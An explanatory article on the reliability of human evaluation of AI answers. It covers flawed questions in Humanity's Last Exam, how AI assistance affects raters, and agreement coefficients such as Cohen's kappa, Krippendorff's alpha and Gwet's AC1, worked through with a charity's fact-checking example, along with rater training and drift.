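The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam with nearly 1,000 contributors and a $500,000 prize pool. They accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions but weren't expected to verify every solution. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

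Choosing questions that AI models fail also tends to select questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong official answer. If the models solve 80% of the other 950, 190 of those remain. A faulty question is removed only if a model gives the same wrong answer. If all 50 remain, they make up 21% of the questions that reviewers receive, up from 5% of those submitted.

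Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* reports that by April 2025 the makers had removed errors reported by the public and replaced some questions. That July, FutureHouse published its audit of the chemistry and biology questions, carried out with an AI research agent and independent experts. It estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions. The literature supported about half of the answers, and another fifth depended on interpretation.

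In their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, the exam's makers estimated an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's estimate, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence for the official answer that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. Part of the gap between the 18% estimate and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how each team settled disagreements. Across all subjects, the makers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%.

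FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, and the exam's makers announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they would keep updating. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They kept 668 unchanged and revised 1,143. They couldn't establish whether the other 689 were valid, so they labelled each with the reason for the uncertainty and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

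For each question that needed repair, two teams of experts separately proposed corrections, and other experts made the final decision. Some of the 1,143 revisions fixed only the explanation or the formatting, so fewer than 1,143 answers were wrong. The eight AI models tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam. On questions where the wording or official answer had been wrong, they scored 30 to 40 points higher.

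Those gains might be slightly too large. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops AI models, and they used several models' answers to help find faults and suggest repairs. That could favour the answers models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. But even a smaller gain would mean the original exam had marked many correct answers wrong.

If the charity asked its pharmacists to approve a list of labels at a glance, they could miss errors, just as the exam's first reviewers did.

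Experts need blinding as well. In Shekar and colleagues' study, three physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated those answers as significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. The two groups contained different people, so knowing the source may not fully explain why their ratings differed.

### When the AI knows more than the reviewer

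Reviewers may also have to judge a system that is better at the task than they are. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while people's majority verdict was correct for 80.6%. People are still useful because they can do better than the AI on particular sentences.

The researchers ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. As AI fact-checkers improve, people may do better on fewer sentences, so evaluators have to keep checking which ones.

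Raters can also use an AI assistant, but their accuracy depends on what it shows them. The researchers tried nine forms of help, including search results, selected quotations and the AI's full reasoning with its verdict. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
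| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better, at 86%, when the AI was right, but significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong, because they tended to go along with it. Search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. With that form of help, the combined method reached 91.3%, about 70 more correct labels than the AI alone.

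Once raters had more practice, search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall. A team that tests an assistant on new raters should test it again a few months later.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem with 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model answered only 46 correctly. Showing people its leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46, but made no significant difference on the other 76. People who saw a wrong AI answer adopted it more than half the time. Their accuracy on those questions didn't fall, so many of them might have been wrong without the AI too, but they weren't providing the independent check the researchers wanted.

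The charity can reduce this risk by having raters record a label before they see anything from an AI. The AI could then show them search results and word-for-word quotations, but not a verdict. Earlier research suggests that committing to a first decision makes people less likely to defer. Recording the first label also lets the charity check how often the AI changed a rater's mind, and whether the change was for the better.

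For difficult claims, raters should also have enough time to read the sources, and should explain how the passage they copied supports their label. A second reviewer can then check the reasoning without trusting the first reviewer's qualifications. Written reasons were useful in the review of Humanity's Last Exam, where Zhai and colleagues checked whether each solution contradicted the official answer.

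## Measuring agreement between raters

Once the charity's two raters have labelled all 200 claims, the charity can measure how often they agree. It should do this with the labels they chose separately, before the adjudicator settles any differences.

Suppose about half the claims are false, and the labels come out as follows.

| | Rater 2: true | Rater 2: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: true | 90 | 10 | 100 |
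| Rater 1: false | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The raters agree on 180 of the 200 claims, or 90%. But two people who never read the claims would also agree on some of them by chance, so researchers usually report a coefficient that corrects for this. One researcher had compared 43 such coefficients by 1988, according to *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007). The coefficients differ mainly in their assumptions about chance agreement, and for some sets of labels the choice of assumption determines whether agreement looks excellent or terrible.

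### Cohen's kappa

The simplest assumption is that inattentive raters toss a coin. They would agree half the time, leaving 50 percentage points of possible agreement above chance. The charity's raters achieved 40 of those points, for a score of 0.80.

This method is flawed because its score depends on how many labels the rubric offers. If the charity had added a third label, "unclear", and neither rater had used it, the expected agreement would fall to 1/3 and the score would rise to 0.85, although no answer's label had changed. Artstein and Poesio make this objection in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, their survey of the main coefficients.

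The psychologist Jacob Cohen used the labels that raters had actually chosen. He introduced his coefficient, kappa, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960):

κ = (Ao − Ae) ÷ (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how much the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance.

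To find Ae, imagine that each rater keeps her own totals but hands out the labels without looking at the claims. Each of the charity's raters marked half the claims true and half false. They would both say "true" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of claims and both say "false" for another 25%, so Ae is 0.50 and

κ = (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

Kappa can also be negative, which means that the raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

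### More raters and missing labels

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who have both labelled every item. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, is for larger groups and counts the pairs of raters who agree on each item. If three raters label a claim true, true and false, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the claim scores a third. The average of these scores across all items is the observed agreement.

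Fleiss calculated the expected agreement by pooling everyone's labels. If 60% of all the labels are "true" and 40% are "false", two labels drawn at random would match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Every item needs the same number of labels, which is awkward if raters can decline to judge a claim, as the charity's raters can.

Krippendorff's alpha allows for gaps. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

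α = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance, again using everyone's pooled labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version for two raters and two labels, which someone can work out by hand:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ (t × f)

Here n is the total number of labels, t and f are the numbers of "true" and "false" labels, and d is the number of claims on which the raters disagree. The charity has 400 labels, 200 of each kind, and 20 disagreements. Alpha is therefore 1 − (399 × 20) ÷ (200 × 200), or 0.80. Using n − 1 instead of n corrects for small samples. With n, the result would be the same as Fleiss' kappa.

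When some labels are missing, alpha uses the remaining pairs, and claims with only one label drop out. Raters tend to decline the hardest claims, so the resulting alpha describes agreement on the easier ones. The charity should therefore report how many claims dropped out.

### Credit for near misses

A claim is labelled true or false, with nothing in between. On a scale from 0 to 2, however, a 1 and a 2 are closer than a 0 and a 2. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, adapted his coefficient so that bigger disagreements count for more:

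weighted κ = 1 − (average weight of the observed disagreements ÷ average weight expected by chance)

The averages include every item, and items on which the raters agree count as 0. On a 0–2 scale, a two-point gap counts as 1, and a one-point gap counts as 0.5 with linear weights or 0.25 with squared weights. Researchers have to say which weights they used, because the choice changes the result.

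Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four raters give 12 items values from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as names for categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as numbers with equal gaps between them.

The same thing happens with real ratings of AI answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three raters scored its answers from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness (whether the chatbot's source documents supported the answer).

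| Quality | All three raters agreed | Fleiss' kappa | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness (39 answers) | 89.7% | 0.848 | 0.894 |
| Correctness (43 answers) | 55.8% | 0.519 | 0.687 |

Alpha is higher because it counts near misses as partial agreement, while Fleiss' kappa counts them as full disagreement. The gap is bigger for correctness, where raters often split between scores of 1 and 2.

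Whether they deserve that credit depends on how the university will use the scores. If it only wants an average, a split between 1 and 2 matters little. But if it would release the chatbot only when nearly every answer scored 2, those splits are disagreements about whether an answer meets the standard, and Fleiss' kappa is the better measure.

### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items:

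ICC = item variance ÷ (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Suppose one rater scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. They put the answers in the same order, but the second rater scores each one a point higher. The formula above, which measures absolute agreement, gives 0.77. A version that measures consistency leaves out the rater variance and gives a perfect 1.

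Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the correlation for both consistency and absolute agreement, along with an older version that doesn't separate differences between raters from other error. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some raters are systematically harsher than others. When two assistants are being compared, this matters a lot if different people rate each one, but less if every rater scores both, since a harsh rater marks both down.

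The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares the raters' differences with the spread between items and doesn't use a model of random labelling. It will therefore be low if all the answers are about equally good, even when the raters are only half a point apart. Researchers also have to say whether their ICC is for one rater's scores or for the average of several, because averages are more reliable.

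### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks kappa overestimates how much agreement comes from chance. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008), he assumes that raters guess only when they don't know the answer, and that they are equally likely to guess either label. Under these assumptions, two raters can agree by chance only if at least one guesses, and when that happens their labels match half the time.

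Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they used the two labels. If p is the share of labels that are "true", his estimate is 4p(1 − p). That comes to 1 for an even split and falls towards 0 as one label takes over. Half of this is the expected agreement:

Ae = 2p(1 − p)

The charity's labels are evenly split, so Ae is 0.50. Putting it into Cohen's formula gives an AC1 of 0.80, the same as kappa.

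The estimate makes sense when one label really is rare, because raters who guessed a lot would then use that label too often. It makes less sense for the table above, because careful raters should label half the claims false if half are false, yet the formula treats that even split as a sign of constant guessing. Gwet's own analysis shows that AC1 can understate agreement most when both labels are about equally common.

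The table summarizes the six coefficients.

| Coefficient | What it takes | What it assumes about chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered labels | Each rater keeps her own totals but labels at random |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered labels | The same, with bigger gaps counting for more |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more raters, unordered labels, the same number per item | Everyone draws at random from the pooled labels |
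| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more raters, labels or numbers, gaps allowed | The same, with a correction for small samples |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, unordered labels | Only some labels are guesses, and fewer when one label dominates |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more raters, numerical scores | Nothing about random labels; it compares raters' differences with the spread between items |

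### The same agreement with few false claims

A good assistant makes few false statements, so the charity's labels would probably look more like this.

| | Rater 2: true | Rater 2: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: true | 178 | 10 | 188 |
| Rater 1: false | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The raters still agree on 180 claims, or 90%. But each now marks 94% of claims true, so raters who kept those totals and labelled at random would agree very often. Both would say "true" for 0.94² = 88.36% of claims and "false" for 0.06² = 0.36%, making Ae 0.8872. Then

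κ = (0.90 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11

The 400 labels are now 376 "true" and 24 "false", so alpha is 1 − (399 × 20) ÷ (376 × 24), or 0.12. AC1 moves the other way. Its expected agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.1128) ÷ (1 − 0.1128), or 0.89.

Calculating agreement separately for each label also helps. The two raters used "false" 24 times in total. They both marked the same claim false only twice, which accounts for four of those 24 labels, so agreement on "false" is 4 ÷ 24, or 0.17.

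| Measure | Half marked false | Few marked false |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "true" | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on "false" | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The raw figure shows how many labels match, but not whether the raters agree on which claims are false. Kappa and alpha show that these raters barely agree on that. They don't show why, or whether the raters would do better on a sample with more errors.

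AC1 is close to the raw figure and, like it, can be high even when raters choose at random which claims to call false. If each rater had picked 12 claims at random and called them false, they would have agreed on about 89% of the claims, and AC1 would have been about 0.87. An AC1 of 0.89 is therefore barely higher than random picking would have produced.

The agreement on "false" is the easiest figure to interpret, and "false" is the label the charity cares about. The figure is not corrected for chance, but that makes little difference here because random labelling with the same totals would produce an agreement of 0.06.

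### Artefact or warning?

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, pointed out the paradox that kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. Researchers have since argued about whether the coefficient or the labels are at fault. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about kappa and alpha have grown since 2013.

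In Gwet's main example, two raters classify 125 people as having or not having a trait. The raters agree on 94.4% of them, but Scott's pi, which Fleiss extended to more than two raters, is slightly below zero, a result Gwet considers absurd. He also ran simulations in which 95% of people had the trait and each rater guessed 5% of the time. By his definition of true reliability, kappa was about 32% to 39% too low, while his own coefficient, AC1, was less than 1% off.

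The simulations, however, make the same assumptions as AC1. Simulated raters either know the correct answer and give it, or guess with equal odds. A real rater who can't tell whether a claim about a drug is true probably doesn't guess that way. She is more likely to mark it true if she has seen mostly true claims or if the answer sounds confident. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's expected agreement cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters label at random.

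Artstein and Poesio defend the low scores. They argue that reliable raters should be able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is very common, raters can agree often without doing so. For them, the real test is whether raters agree on the rare category. In Gwet's example, one rater found two people without the trait and the other found five, but none of these people were the same.

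They also show why kappa behaves this way. When two raters have the same totals,

κ = δ ÷ (δ + ε) − ε ÷ (1 − δ − ε)

where δ is the share of items that both give the rare label and ε is half the share on which they disagree. For the charity, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.05, so κ = 0.167 − 0.053 = 0.11. The first number is the agreement on "false". The second is small whenever disagreements are rare, so kappa for a rare label is mostly a measure of agreement on that label.

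The dispute is partly about what "reliability" means. Hayes and Krippendorff hold that a coefficient should be zero when the labels have no connection with the items. *Do not force agreement* (2016) argues instead that reliability coefficients indicate how much raters agree, and accuses Krippendorff of redefining "reliability" arbitrarily.

The charity's two tables show that each side is partly right. Suppose each rater labels any claim correctly 94.7% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they would produce the first table if half the claims were false, and the second if only one or two of the 200 were false. Kappa would fall from 0.80 to 0.11 even though the raters were just as accurate, so a low kappa is not enough reason to call them careless.

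But the second table could also come from much worse raters. Suppose 72 of the 200 claims are false, and each rater catches only one in six of them and never marks a true claim false. On average, they would again agree that two claims are false and disagree on 20. No agreement coefficient can distinguish these two possibilities, because both produce the same labels.

Either way, the charity has a problem. In the first case, about 10 of the 12 claims that each rater marked false are really true. In the second, the raters have missed most of the errors, as Cecil and Freedman's first-pass raters did. The low kappa is therefore a fair warning about the "false" labels, although it doesn't show what is wrong with them. (The reasons for disagreement need a separate investigation.)

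### When kappa rises because raters differ

Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, in which kappa goes up because the raters use the labels differently. Suppose the first rater had said "true" and the second "false" in all 20 disagreements in the second table. The first rater would have marked 2 claims false and the second 22. Raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would rise from 0.11 to 0.15.

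This happens because raters with such different totals would agree less often by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious fault, since a systematic difference between raters is evidence of unreliability. Alpha stays at 0.12 because it pools the raters' labels.

Artstein and Poesio are more forgiving of coefficients that give extra credit when raters with different tendencies agree. They compare the raters to two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist, who often disagree. When both recommend the same share, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two optimists. Artstein and Poesio still recommend a pooled coefficient, such as alpha, for checking whether other raters would produce the same labels. They add that the choice of coefficient usually makes little difference in practice, and even less as the number of raters grows.

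### Balancing the sample

Researchers can avoid a low kappa by choosing a sample with more of the rare label. Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) did this at Microsoft in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They had AI models turn written rules for call centres into computer workflows, which an automated grader marked as valid or invalid. To check the grader, two of the researchers labelled 100 workflows without seeing its verdicts. The team chose 50 workflows that the grader had passed and 50 that it had failed "to neutralize the prevalence effect" on kappa.

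Human raters agreed with the grader on 91% of the workflows, for a kappa of 0.82. Half the workflows in the sample were ones the grader had passed, and half were ones it had failed. This is a sensible way to check both kinds of verdict, because a random sample from a good system might contain only a handful of failures. But kappa depends on the mix of passes and failures, and the grader passed about 89% of workflows from the best systems in the study. If people would overturn 9% of the grader's passes and 9% of its failures, as the overall figure suggests, agreement on those systems would still be 91%, but kappa would be about 0.64.

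The charity could use a balanced sample too, perhaps by adding claims that an AI model had flagged as doubtful. It would then have to record how it chose the claims and weight them back to their usual proportions before estimating agreement on ordinary answers. It also couldn't compare the kappa from its balanced sample with the kappa from someone else's random sample.

### Confidence intervals

An agreement coefficient calculated from 200 claims would have come out differently with another 200, and the bootstrap estimates by how much. The charity draws one of its 200 claims at random, with both labels attached, records it and puts it back. It does this 200 times, so some claims will appear twice or more and others not at all. It then calculates kappa for the new set and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting kappas form a 95% confidence interval.

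For the first table, the interval for kappa is about 0.71 to 0.88. For the second, it is about −0.06 to 0.33, and the interval for agreement on "false" is 0 to almost 0.4. These last two intervals are wide because the raters agreed on only two false claims, and about one resampled set in seven contains neither. The interval for AC1 is much narrower, about 0.83 to 0.94, but that doesn't make the "false" labels more trustworthy.

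If the 200 claims came from, say, 40 answers, the charity should draw whole answers from the hat instead of single claims. Claims from the same answer often raise the same difficulty, and treating them as unrelated would make the interval too narrow.

Hayes and Krippendorff use a slightly different bootstrap for alpha, which draws pairs of ratings instead of whole items. In their example, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, on a scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha for the ranked scale was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.80 and about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70.

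Some widely used software calculates the confidence interval for Fleiss' kappa incorrectly. Fleiss' original formula for kappa's uncertainty assumes that raters agree no more than chance would predict. It can be used to test whether kappa is above zero, but Gwet says it isn't valid for a confidence interval. *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* reports that researchers routinely misuse the formula, which is built into programs such as SPSS.

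Testing whether kappa is above zero isn't very useful. Cohen called it "trivial" to know only that kappa is better than chance, because people expect much more from a measurement.

Small samples can make good results look more certain than they are. In Iyer and colleagues' study, only 22 of the 100 workflows had labels from both raters. The raters agreed on 20 of them, for a kappa of 0.82, but a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1. None of these intervals accounts for the choice of raters, so they can't show how well two other people would have agreed.

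### Where 0.6 and 0.8 come from

Many papers describe agreement between raters with labels that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. A kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but they thought them a useful guide.

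Content analysts, who classify things such as newspaper articles, tend to be stricter. They often follow Krippendorff in treating 0.8 as good and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace how these numbers came to be treated as rules. Krippendorff had offered the 0.67 limit very cautiously, and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". For the ICC, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses a guideline under which values below 0.5 are poor, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and above 0.9 is excellent.

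How strong the agreement appears can therefore depend on which coefficient a researcher picks. On Landis and Koch's scale, the correctness ratings in Farinas and colleagues' study show moderate agreement by Fleiss' kappa and substantial agreement by alpha. The charity's second table shows "slight" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using this scale for AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's. Farinas and colleagues also call an alpha of 0.553 for another task "substantial", although it falls in the scale's "moderate" band.

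The level of agreement needed also depends on how the labels will be used. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations in which AI models learned well from unreliable labels if the raters' disagreements were random, but badly from fairly reliable labels if the disagreements followed a pattern. A single cut-off for agreement therefore can't separate labels that work for training from those that don't.

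The charity could instead ask whether the disagreements are large enough to change its decision. The adjudicator's rulings on the 20 disputed claims could put the share of false claims anywhere from 45% to 55% in the first table, and from 1% to 11% in the second. If the charity would recommend an assistant with a 1% error rate but not one with 11%, the raters haven't agreed well enough, whatever the coefficient.

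## Training raters and finding out why they still disagree

The charity's two raters disagreed about 20 of their 200 claims, and an agreement coefficient can't show why. One rater may have been careless, the rubric may have been vague, or the claims may have been impossible to judge without more information. Training can prevent some of these disagreements, and checks built into the labelling can help explain others.

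### From draft rubric to real labels

The charity could train its raters like this:

1. Draft the rubric, with an example for each label.
2. Have both raters separately label about 30 practice claims and write down their reasons.
3. Compare the reasons to find out which rules the raters read differently.
4. Rewrite those rules.
5. Test the new rubric on claims that neither rater has seen.
6. Start the real labelling if they agree well enough. Otherwise, return to step 3.

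Suppose one practice claim is "Antihistamines make you drowsy". One rater marks it true because many antihistamines do, and the other marks it false because several common ones rarely do. Both know the facts, but the rubric has no rule for general statements with exceptions. The charity might add a rule that such a claim is false if it is wrong about any widely used medicine in the group.

Raters should be tested on new claims because they have already discussed the old ones. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a dataset of news summaries for which the experts' kappa rose from 0.41 in the first round of scoring to 0.71 in the second. If experts rescore the same summaries, such a rise may only mean that they corrected their earlier scores. New summaries would show whether they had learned to apply the criteria in the same way.

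Raters should also compare reasons when their labels match. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked people to explain their judgements about whether one sentence followed from another. In about 13% of the dataset, people chose the same label for different reasons. The charity's raters might both reject the claim that children with a fever can take aspirin. One knows that aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children, while the other wrongly believes that aspirin doesn't lower a fever. The second rater will probably mislabel a claim about giving aspirin to adults with a fever.

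### The astronomy pilot

Raters can disagree even when they have careful instructions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested AI systems that proposed astronomy research questions based on papers published before a cutoff date. Annotators read summaries of later papers and decided whether researchers had answered each question, partly addressed it, asked it without answering it, or ignored it.

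A non-expert involved in the project and a professional annotation team separately labelled 90 questions without knowing which system had produced them. They had worked examples and a fixed order for making decisions, but they chose the same label less than half the time, and their kappa was 0.17.

Mao attributes the disagreement to the labels rather than the annotators. To mark a question as answered, an annotator had to decide whether later papers had "substantially" resolved it, and the instructions didn't make clear how sceptical to be. Mao proposes using fewer labels, defining them by conditions that people can check, and requiring a minimum level of human agreement before releasing the test or scoring any AI grader against it.

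One pair of annotators can't show whether they disagreed because the labels were at fault or because the two were a poor match. But the proposed minimum is sensible, because an AI grader's score means little if people can't agree on the correct labels. Agreement between AI graders can't replace agreement between people, since two recent AI graders in the pilot had a kappa of 0.60 with each other and only 0.21 with the professional team.

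A single minimum kappa would be hard to set because kappa falls when one label is rare. The charity could instead require a minimum level of agreement on the label "false", measured on practice claims that include many false ones.

### Entry tests and hidden claims

Some projects make raters pass a test before they start. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a review of security research, 32 annotators classified papers rather than AI answers. Each first had to get at least 95 of 100 practice items right, and all passed, with a median score of 97. On the real papers, pairs of annotators agreed on the main classification 89.8% of the time. If two annotators were each right 97% of the time and made mistakes independently, they would agree on at least 94% of papers. So the real papers were probably harder than the test, assuming the test covered the same decision.

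A test also needs enough false claims. If only 6 of 100 are false, someone who marks everything true will score 94.

Raters who pass may lose concentration later, so evaluators hide items with known answers among the real ones. Some of these hidden items are very easy, to catch people who aren't reading. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and some of the pairs were identical.

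Harder items test whether raters understand the rubric. *Play Favorites* (2025) removed annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks and had other annotators redo their work. It also checked the annotators' labels against those of a more experienced team on 210 randomly chosen examples and found an average accuracy of 91%.

A short check gives only a rough idea of a rater's accuracy. Suppose the charity hides 20 claims and requires at least 17 correct labels. A rater who is right 90% of the time would fail about 13% of the time, while one who is right 75% of the time would pass about 23% of the time. The charity should therefore read a rater's explanations and check its own answers before dismissing her.

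### Giving the same rater the same claim again

Evaluators can also test whether raters give the same item the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 items, 50 for each of four tasks, and then label them again two weeks later. The table shows how often the crowdworkers matched their own earlier labels and how often they matched one another's.

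| Task | Same rater, two weeks later | Different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or neutral? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does this phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Much of the disagreement between raters may have had nothing to do with different opinions, because they changed about a quarter of their own labels. But the researchers picked these items because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary items.

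Abercrombie and colleagues suggest investigating why raters disagree by comparing how well their labels match one another's with how well they match their own earlier labels. If raters match their own labels but not one another's, they may hold different views. If they match neither, the items may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may be careless. The idea is reasonable, but it failed its first test, in which two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their sorting didn't predict either kind of agreement, and they struggled to agree on it, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

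Raters may remember their first answer if they see an item again too soon. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reduced this risk by waiting before repeating an item and reversing the order of its two responses. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. The same raters agreed much less with one another about whether two responses meant the same thing (a correlation of 0.445), so they probably had stable but different standards.

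A rater's own labels are also cheaper to collect than an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that a rater's own labels can be a better check on their effort when the task is to choose a preferred answer, because a careful rater and an expert may have different tastes. But a rater can be consistently wrong, so the charity also needs claims with known answers.

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether AI graders give consistent verdicts by running three models from 2024 and 2025 three times each with the same instructions. Krippendorff's alpha across the runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the models judged whether a summary was faithful to an article, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose between two conversations. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

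Turning off the randomness in each model's output made it repeat its answers exactly but did not make it more accurate. Taking the majority verdict from three ordinary runs helped a little, raising the best model's accuracy on summaries from 79.4% to 80.6%. Haldar and Hockenmaier couldn't make the same comparison for people because the benchmarks they used contained no repeat human ratings, and they urge researchers to collect such ratings.

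### Monitoring for drift

Raters can gradually change how they apply a rubric, which is called drift. Earlier research reviewed by Abercrombie and colleagues found that people's consistency with their own labels fell steadily as the time between labeling sessions grew from one week to a month. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and four students scored the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.82. All four students were less consistent, and the 95% confidence interval for the least consistent student's kappa was 0.46 to 0.68.

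The charity could mix a few repeated claims and a few with known answers into each week's work. It needs both because two raters who discuss their work may drift together, and their agreement would stay high even as their labels became less accurate. If the charity finds drift, it should retrain the raters and have them relabel everything since the last good check. As long as the two assistants' claims stay mixed, drift should affect both assistants about equally.

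### Separating strict raters from weak answers

A careful, consistent rater may still be stricter than her colleagues. Suppose two raters score different sets of answers, and one averages 4 out of 5 while the other averages 3. The second rater may be stricter, or she may have scored worse answers. If both raters also scored the same 20 answers and the second averaged a point lower on those too, strictness is the better explanation.

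A many-facet Rasch model makes this comparison for many raters at once. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(P<sub>k</sub> ÷ P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

P<sub>k</sub> is the chance that an answer gets score k, and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the chance that it gets the score just below. θ is the answer's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is how hard it is to move up to score k. In their version, τ can differ between raters, which helps identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

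Suppose there are only two scores, "acceptable" and "unacceptable". An answer has a quality of 2, the criterion's difficulty is 0.5 and τ is 0. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has log odds of 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 of accepting the answer, which is an 88% chance. A strict rater with a severity of 1 has log odds of 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is a 62% chance.

In practice, nobody knows these values beforehand, so a computer looks for the set that best fits all the ratings. It can do this only if the sets of answers the raters score overlap, but they don't have to be identical. If rater 1 shares some answers with rater 2, and rater 2 shares others with rater 3, the model can compare all three raters.

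Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the statistical model to 15 people's scores for news summaries from 19 sources, including AI models and human writers. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above it. One of the two had received scores from an unusually strict rater who also favoured the middle of the scale.

The researchers call this a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each source of summaries, so the adjusted scores may not be comparable. They could not estimate a version that included all the sources together.

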